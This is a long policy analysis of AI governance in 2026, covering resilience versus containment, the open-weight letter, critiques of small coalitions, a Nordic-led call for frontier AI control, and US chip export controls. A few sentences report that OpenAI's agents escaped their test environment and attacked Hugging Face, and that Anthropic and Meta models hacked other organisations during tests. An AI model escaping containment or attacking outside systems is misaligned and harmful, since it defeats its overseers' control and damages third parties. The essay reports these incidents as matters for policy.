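Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI. They expect those controls to weaken as more organisations train powerful models, and they note that safeguards can fail even now. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Restrictions can also do harm. Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to bioterrorists, but also to students and to scientists fighting disease.

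But adaptation rarely happens by itself. Somebody has to identify a threat, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues call a society's capacity to do this resilience, and they note that measures against smoking took decades even after its dangers were widely understood. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which builds on their work, describes a tension between coping with a shock by preserving existing structures and adapting by changing them. Resilience is also hard to measure. It is much harder for a government to tell whether its hospitals are ready for an attack than to count the chips it has refused to export.

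### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change how they work. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

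"AI as Normal Technology" doubts that developers can make a model that nobody can misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would fail honest customers. But if the model judges each request separately, a criminal can divide a fraud into steps that all look innocent. The main protection therefore has to come from email filters, browsers, secure operating systems and staff training, which engineers and companies have spent decades improving against human attackers.

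Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would make the world more fragile. If most applications relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only employees of a few companies would have the access needed for deep safety research. And a single leak of a model's weights could defeat the policy, leaving the world without the defences it would otherwise have built.

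They recommend many measures that would be useful however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They also favour open releases and more competition, though they admit these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They consider that risk speculative because they expect companies to catch unreliable systems in minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives reason to doubt this expectation.

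In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about AI and jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They define such action by three features: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes, for instance through an emergency declaration. The more of these features an action has, the stronger the justification they would demand.

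By this standard, the law that Amodei proposed in November is only partly extraordinary. It is precautionary, but a legislature would have to pass it, and it would restrict the party responsible if the danger comes from a company's own agents. The Trump administration came closer to an extraordinary measure earlier in the year, when it banned worldwide access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. Lawfare reports that officials acted because they feared cyberattacks, and that they lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

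Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear nonproliferation to show what extraordinary intervention requires. Nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce it to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan find no such bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well known and rival states can match the frontier within months.

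Advanced chips are the obvious counterexample. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on them a modest measure that reasonable people can support to keep a national lead. They doubt that chip controls can keep a dangerous capability from the public while developers release open-weight models and sell access to closed ones. To prevent public access, a government would have to restrict both, and its demands would grow as AI improved. They ask supporters of control to say in advance where they would stop, including whether they would limit researchers' movement between countries.

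Governments have so far spent little on resilience, and the essay gives a plausible explanation. Resilience needs legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and power companies to act, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. It also feels fair to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from repairing cyber infrastructure. That worry is reasonable, but a scare about AI could also persuade a government to pay for repairs it had neglected.

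Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt technology, which is slow. This is awkward for their position because if hospitals and water companies take years to adopt useful AI, they will probably take years to adopt AI defences as well, while a criminal can start using a model on the day it appears.

### The open-weight letter

Supporters of letting AI spread gained powerful allies in July 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although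 both sell mostly closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but Anthropic had not signed.

Much of the letter is about economics. Open weights let a university or a small firm adapt an advanced model without training one, keep its data on its own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban. They argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company can. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, possibly in ways that outsiders cannot see.

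The signatories compare this to open-source software, where outsiders find flaws by reading the code. The comparison is only partly convincing, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and a developer who fixes an open model cannot recall the dangerous copies. Defenders could also get comparable capabilities through accounts on closed models. Open weights help most where defenders cannot send confidential data to another company or where a closed model refuses legitimate security work.

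Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denied that he had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them, though it would protect companies like his from competition. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and the controls on chips and distillation that he later included in his plan to pace the frontier.

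He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted testers to settle the question before a model is released. He is right that the letter assumes its conclusion. But a test before release can only show how much a model helps an attacker. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on how fast hospitals install patches and health services distribute vaccines, which no test of the model can measure.

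Both sides have money at stake. Many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or applications, and cheap models increase demand for all three. Anthropic sells closed models, and Axios reports that the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business.

### If attack outruns defence

Adaptation suits fraud because victims survive and defenders can learn from thousands of attempts, but an engineered epidemic might allow neither. Amodei fears that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He expects defence to take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, in which case even a better model would not protect the defenders.

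Adaptation takes time even where defence is easier. In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon explain that software companies cannot fix each flaw as soon as AI finds it, because they must test every patch. A bad patch can do great damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did to airports in 2024. Customers must then test the patch again while keeping their own services running. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that Mythos and other new models have greatly sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. Defenders therefore need somebody to hold back the most capable models for a while, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos first to a small group of organisations under Project Glasswing.

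In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell prefer measures that act later in the chain, since these usually interfere less with legitimate use. They suggest that the case for restricting a capability is strongest when misuse would be especially harmful, other measures do not work well alone, and the restriction can be narrow. An engineered epidemic clearly meets the first condition and may well meet the second. The third is harder to meet, because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps people who make vaccines.

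Supporters of adaptation reply that a virus design is only the beginning of an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan list what else an attacker needs, including materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is a good reply as long as those materials are hard to get. If they are as widely available as Amodei fears, screening will fail, and people will have to rely on vaccines, protective equipment and early detection, all of which take time to prepare.

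DNA screening is also a kind of containment. It limits access to a scarce input, much as a supplier group does, but the input is genetic material rather than computing power. Bernardi and colleagues would classify it as avoidance because it leaves the AI model alone. So in biology, the two sides partly disagree about which bottleneck to control.

Containment may also provide less time than its supporters promise. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies to mean that they no longer think they can keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, estimate that open-weight models lag by about eight months, while Amodei expects biological defence to take years. Ee and Kraprayoon compare leaving the extra time unused to China's "zero Covid" policy,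 which kept the virus out for two years. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed because many elderly people were still unvaccinated and the vaccines were weaker than Western ones.

In practice the positions overlap a good deal. Toner says that many people who speak of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, and she wants something similar. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access might help in the short run and that tests before release could give defenders time. Zelikow and colleagues, who favor containment, expect their measures to slow proliferation but not prevent it.

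They still disagree about what to do if the buffer runs out before the defences are ready. A government that believed it risked an epidemic would have strong reasons to keep extending the restrictions. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan fear this because each extension would have to reach more people to work.

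## The case against leaving the decision to a small coalition

Some critics object to the coalition itself, while supporters of containment and supporters of adaptation argue mainly about whether a coalition can hold back a dangerous technology, and for how long. Many of these critics agree that somebody must control dangerous AI, but they do not want to leave the decision to a few governments and firms meeting in private.

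Critics of small coalitions complain that large companies would write rules to suit themselves, that countries outside the coalition would bear burdens they had not agreed to, and that nobody could hold the coalition to account. These complaints often appear together, but the people who make them can want opposite things. An investor who fears that big companies will write the rules usually wants fewer rules, while a prime minister who fears that nobody supervises those companies wants more.

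### Rules that only large companies can afford

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it doesn't require bribery. A large company can gain from a strict rule if the rule hurts its rivals more. Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $5 million. A company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.01% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million spends half. If the start-up gives up, the large company has one fewer competitor.

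OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, but both have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which compete with their closed ones. The White House adviser David Sacks is suspicious of such warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, he and other critics say that rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Vice President JD Vance made a similar argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, saying that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents.

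Start-ups and researchers who rely on open models worry about access as well as cost. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Advocates also fear the campaign against distillation, because officials who treat distillation as theft of intellectual property may end up restricting open models whose developers copied nobody. A small developer could find it hard to prove that it hadn't copied another model.

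The usual reply is that a law can exempt small developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such a law might, for example, apply only to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI each year. The law Amodei proposed in November would also cover only frontier companies.

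A threshold of this kind deals with most of the start-ups' complaint about cost. It does less for supporters of open models, because no open-weight developer, however rich, could obey a law that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. And as costs fall, an exempt company will eventually be able to build what the law was meant to control. Legislators could lower the threshold to cover that company, but then the start-ups would have their original complaint again.

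A self-interested proposal may also be right, so it isn't enough to ask who benefits. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them, but the law may still save lives.

The rules a company supports offer some evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wants to hamper its rivals will tend to support rules it already meets, oppose exemptions for small firms and resist penalties that could fall on itself. One that believes its own warnings should accept rules that slow its best products, and let outsiders judge whether it obeys them. Independent tests would matter more than evidence about motives, because they bear on whether the rule is needed. If evaluators with no stake in the result found that open models gave attackers little extra help, the case for restricting those models would be weak even if everyone proposing it were sincere. Once a law is in force, researchers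 could check whether new companies still enter the market and whether the regulator ever punishes a large one.

The limited evidence points both ways. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts frontier safety bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Anthropic's choice does not look like an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but it is still compatible with regulatory capture, because Anthropic can pay for two tests a year more easily than a newcomer can.

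In Europe, leading AI companies have asked for a larger role in writing the rules. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue for safety practices developed by the industry alongside government oversight, which they think would avoid a "race to the bottom". The companies know their own models best, but this arrangement would also make regulatory capture easiest, and hardest for outsiders to detect.

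### What happens to those left out

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered the United Nations a plan for giving them up. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing nuclear energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

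The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors early on, while the United States kept its bombs until it was satisfied with the system. Soviet officials also expected America's friends to hold a majority in the new authority. Their delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The Americans refused to give up their bombs in exchange for a promise. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

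Unfairness explains only part of the Soviet refusal. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and he might have refused any plan that stopped it. The episode is still some evidence against Amodei's hope that a wider American lead would make limits easier to negotiate with China. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up rather than accept limits. One case cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that a country that is behind may see an offer of limits as an attempt to keep it behind.

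Baruch's plan would at least have ended with everyone under the same rules, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided countries permanently. Only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear material. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, with no deadline, that countries will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

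India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argued that it should stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons as well as stop other countries from getting them. India refused to sign. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, called the non-proliferation system "nuclear apartheid".

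India also had reasons to stay out that a fairer treaty would not have removed. It had lost a war to China in 1962, China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and India had no nuclear-armed ally pledged to defend it. Nearly every other country eventually joined, which suggests that an unequal bargain can attract members if it offers them enough.

An AI coalition would find it harder to share the peaceful uses of its technology without also sharing the dangerous ones. A country can run nuclear power stations without owning a bomb, and inspectors can check that it doesn't have one. But the same AI model may be useful to both a drug company and a poisoner, so a coalition that withholds the model to stop the poisoner also keeps the drug company from using it to develop medicines.

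Similar complaints about AI now come from governments and campaigners outside the leading group. Brookings (2026) describes two meetings held within about six weeks that summer. The heads of AI companies joined the G7 leaders in Évian, France, and the UN gathered all 193 of its members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the trade publication Capacity, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape the world's AI rules in a closed session at the G7. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want a more inclusive dialogue and not "a race between a handful of countries or companies". They argue that AI's environmental effects, such as data centres' use of electricity and water, often harm vulnerable people most.

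Some countries that could expect good treatment from Washington still want their own technology. In April 2026, ministers from Canada and Finland issued the *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026). Sovereign technology is technology that a country controls itself. France, Germany and the European Commission planned a European Frontier AI Initiative for early 2026. The think tank CFG expected it to be the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world and wanted it to include frontier research under European control.

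If such projects succeed, a coalition that refused to share would have new suppliers to persuade. But only a few governments can afford to try. Most countries would have to accept the coalition's terms or use whatever open models remained, so the threat to build an alternative mainly helps countries that already have bargaining power.

An invitation to join a club can also change a government's view of it. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including India, signed a declaration on protecting the technology and supply chains behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). India had objected to a nuclear club for decades, but it joined this AI club when the United States offered it a place. This suggests that governments dislike clubs partly because they are outside them.

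### Who checks the controllers

A company that can cut off a criminal's access to its model can also cut off a hospital whose government has quarrelled with the United States. The American order against Mythos in June 2026 affected users worldwide. Supporters of open-weight models see it as an advantage that no company can decide who uses them.

That month, the G7 leaders discussed a partial answer, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models (Techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). Partners would presumably get more reliable access, but unless the scheme also bound the United States, an American president could still decide that a partner was no longer trusted.

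A government that misuses its power over AI at home may lose a court case or an election. Foreigners who depend on the same technology cannot vote in that election, and may have no right to sue. Companies answer to their owners and to the governments where they operate, but those governments need the companies' help to understand what they are regulating. Zelikow and colleagues accept this dependence when they give private firms most of the technical work in their proposed inner circle. The arrangement may be unavoidable for now, but the firms would supply much of the evidence others use to judge them.

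Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). AI companies have themselves asked for some supervision. Gizmodo reported in June that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog.

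A coalition could make itself more accountable without admitting everybody. It could publish its criteria for granting access and let anyone it refuses appeal to a person outside the coalition. Emergency restrictions could expire unless the members voted to renew them. Secrecy would limit these measures, because the inner circle that Zelikow and colleagues describe would work with classified intelligence, and fully explaining why a model is dangerous might help an attacker.

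### The September 2026 call

Støre and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched a more open alternative in New York on 21 September 2026. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories say that AI must remain under human direction and that rapid development poses serious risks. They make three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
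2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and evaluators they can trust.
3. Members of the UN should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

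Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

Reports differ slightly on how many countries signed. The Finnish list has 22 names, but two are Finland's president and prime minister, and another is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. That leaves 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The call remains open to other leaders, so the number may have grown.

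The signatories committed to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves governments to negotiate the capability levels. The leaders also did not directly ask for AI to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The call addresses exclusion better than it addresses the other complaints about a closed coalition. Its signatories want expertise to reach every region and oversight that does not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Independent evaluation and shared incident reports would also make it easier to hold companies to account. The call does less to address capture. It contains no exemption for small developers, and whoever drafts the common standards will probably depend on the large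 companies for advice.

The demand for tests before deployment is also poorly suited to preventing accidents like the recent ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping their test environment, and The Straits Times reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also hacked other organisations during tests. The damage did not depend on any of these companies releasing a model to the public. Governments would also need rules for training and internal use, like those in Amodei's proposed law.

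### Legitimacy without the leaders

The call's twenty signatories are only about a tenth of the UN's membership, and none is in Latin America. But they include rich and poor countries from several continents, and anyone may join. They therefore have a better claim to speak for the people AI affects than a meeting of the G7 and a few executives does. That claim is weakened by the fact that citizens of some signatories, such as the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, cannot vote out their governments.

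Neither the United States nor China signed, and Stanciuc notes that Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either. An inspection body needs access to the places where companies train and test their models, and most of the leading frontier AI companies are in the United States and China. The IAEA is a poor precedent because it began work in 1957 with the United States and the Soviet Union both as members, while neither leading AI power has agreed to support this body.

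The signatories have some power. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its large market, and the Netherlands makes machines that advanced chip factories need. But a company can use a model internally without selling it in Europe, and the leaders did not propose withholding anything from countries that refused to take part.

Wider groups have included both the United States and China before. Both signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 (BusinessLIVE, 2023), and the UK government listed Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria among the other countries that endorsed it. They agreed mainly to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding and work on policies to reduce those risks. In February 2025, China signed the declaration of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain declined to, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI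 Safety Declaration*. So a broad, undemanding text may attract the leading powers, but it does not always do so.

The September call also suggests that wide groups are not always slow. Digi.no reported on 16 September that Støre was in close contact with other leaders about AI, and five days later the call had the support of 20 countries. Leaders can sign quickly when their promises are unenforceable. Negotiating the powers of an inspection body would take much longer, because each government would need to know what inspectors could see and what would happen to a country that kept them out.

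Some of the absent countries have pursued similar aims separately. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reports. France issued its own appeal, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in November. Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to share methods for testing advanced AI and to look for ways their international initiatives could support each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations, but testers can start comparing methods without waiting for a treaty. Such bilateral work may be the most practical early result of the September initiative, although the joint statement does not mention that initiative.

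AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should stop waiting for a world agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that those companies will carry on during years of negotiation. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the European Union and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

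This would be faster than building an institution, and courts would give accused companies a public hearing. But it would leave the decision with two powerful authorities, which does little for a country with no influence over either. And although the threat of prison might make an executive more careful about hacking, a prosecution after an engineered epidemic would come too late for the victims.

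## Whether AI has a bottleneck that a coalition can control

To use a bottleneck, a coalition must also be able to trace where the scarce input goes. Advanced chips and the machines that make them are the only inputs to a frontier model that come close to being both scarce and traceable.

| Input | Who has it | How easily inspectors can trace it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines | A few companies, mainly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Easily, because the machines are huge and need regular servicing |
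| Advanced chips | Mostly American designers and their Asian manufacturers | With difficulty, because chips are small, though the data centres that use thousands of them are hard to hide |
| Electricity | Every large economy | Easily, but no coalition can cut off another large country's supply |
| Data | Anyone who can copy the internet, and firms with private records | Hardly at all |
| Algorithms | Anyone who reads the research, and firms with trade secrets | Hardly at all |
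| Skilled people | Mainly the United States and China | Inspectors can see where people work but not what they know |
| Weights | The developer, until somebody steals or publishes them | Hardly at all once somebody has copied them |

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company that competes with Chinese developers, accepts that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. It argues that China's main shortage is computing power.

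Several companies have to cooperate to make an advanced chip. Nvidia, a US company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The finest circuits have to be printed with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that do this. Chinese manufacturers have to use older machines, which still need foreign servicing. These manufacturers also cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip fast enough that it doesn't sit idle.

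As a result, China makes few advanced chips. David Feith, who supports stricter controls, cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also supports controls, but both sets of figures would have to be many times too low for China to be close to self-sufficient.

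China controls bottlenecks of its own. It has at times banned exports of the critical minerals gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2026 its suspension of that ban was about to expire, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Washington therefore has to expect retaliation when it tightens its rules on chips.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

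Until October 2022, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best chips. That month the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands also tightened their rules on chipmaking technology, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026). Without these tighter rules, Chinese manufacturers could have bought Dutch and Japanese machines to replace the American ones.

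The rules on the chips themselves have been much less steady. They restricted chips above a certain performance, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for China. After the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia sold China the H20, which complied with them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

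The Biden administration tried to control chips worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms, and would also have controlled exports of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

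In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the American government charged a 25% tariff. By the end of May officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026).

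But approval did not guarantee delivery. Beijing was encouraging its companies to use Chinese chips, and about 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping such chips to China but did not explain why.

A bottleneck helps only while the government that controls it is willing to use it. American policy on the same few products changed several times in two years, partly because Nvidia lobbied to keep selling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that competing in China helps preserve American leadership and that a complete ban would speed up the development of Chinese chips, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for sales of the H200 chip, and Nvidia passed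 on comments from two intended buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether officials adopted any of them.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken chips to China with as much computing power as 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. (Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, as a unit of computing power.) The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI added up cases from indictments and news reports, many of them untested in court, and compared the result with estimates of sales on China's grey market. Resellers there may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

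Inspectors have had little chance of keeping up. The United States had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. That December, one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. Prosecutors allege that the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which it had sent to China. The number of officers was due to reach 20 by the end of 2026.

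Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), it did not expressly forbid a data centre in Malaysia from buying the chips and renting their computing power to a Chinese company over the internet. Mint cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that such remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggling another 22%.

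Washington may have had reasons to leave remote access open. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that remote access let American officials see what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved business for American suppliers, and gave the United States something it could threaten to withdraw. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip overnight, but not to a smuggled one.

On 19 November 2026 the United States acted on that threat. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced chips. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia,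 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights.

The November rule has weak points. It exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social network, yet ByteDance and Alibaba run such businesses and also develop advanced models. Its legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it power to regulate this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Industry officials told Mint that some data-centre operators may also respond by smuggling their chips into China.

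Companies show early signs of taking the rule seriously. The day after it came into force, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator from Dubai, cancelled a $49 million land deal it had announced four days earlier. According to Mint's source, Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. But it will take months to see whether the rule leaves Chinese developers with less computing power.

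### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese technology executives, who are well placed to know, say that chips matter. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Anthropic lists several Chinese executives who blame a shortage of computing power for holding back their models. Companies would also have little reason to pay smugglers a large premium for chips they did not need.

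Chinese developers have still stayed close to the frontier. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites the strength of models such as DeepSeek's as evidence that better techniques can make up for scarce computing power. It also points to CoCom, the Western export-control group of the Cold War, whose controls delayed its targets but did not stop them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that the chip controls coincided with faster production of Chinese chips, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open models.

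This evidence would be stronger if Chinese developers had managed without the restricted chips. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China (Singh, 2026, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of Chinese models. If these findings are right, the models show that enforcement was poor and are weaker evidence of what China could do without American chips.

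It is also hard to blame the controls for China's efforts to make its own chips. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its main programmes to support the industry years before 2022. The controls may have given Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, but Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of the H20 and H200 suggests it would have pushed them to do so anyway.

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. That would require comparing how they would have done if they could buy chips freely with how they would have done if they could neither smuggle nor rent them. Their actual access has been somewhere in between.

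The controls may also have changed Chinese companies' goals. Kyle Chan told a House committee that limits on computing power and capital are among the reasons China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models, widespread adoption and robots. A control aimed at the most powerful models would do little to restrict these. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can use them to collect valuable industrial data even if controls on training succeed.

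### Four ways round a shortage of chips

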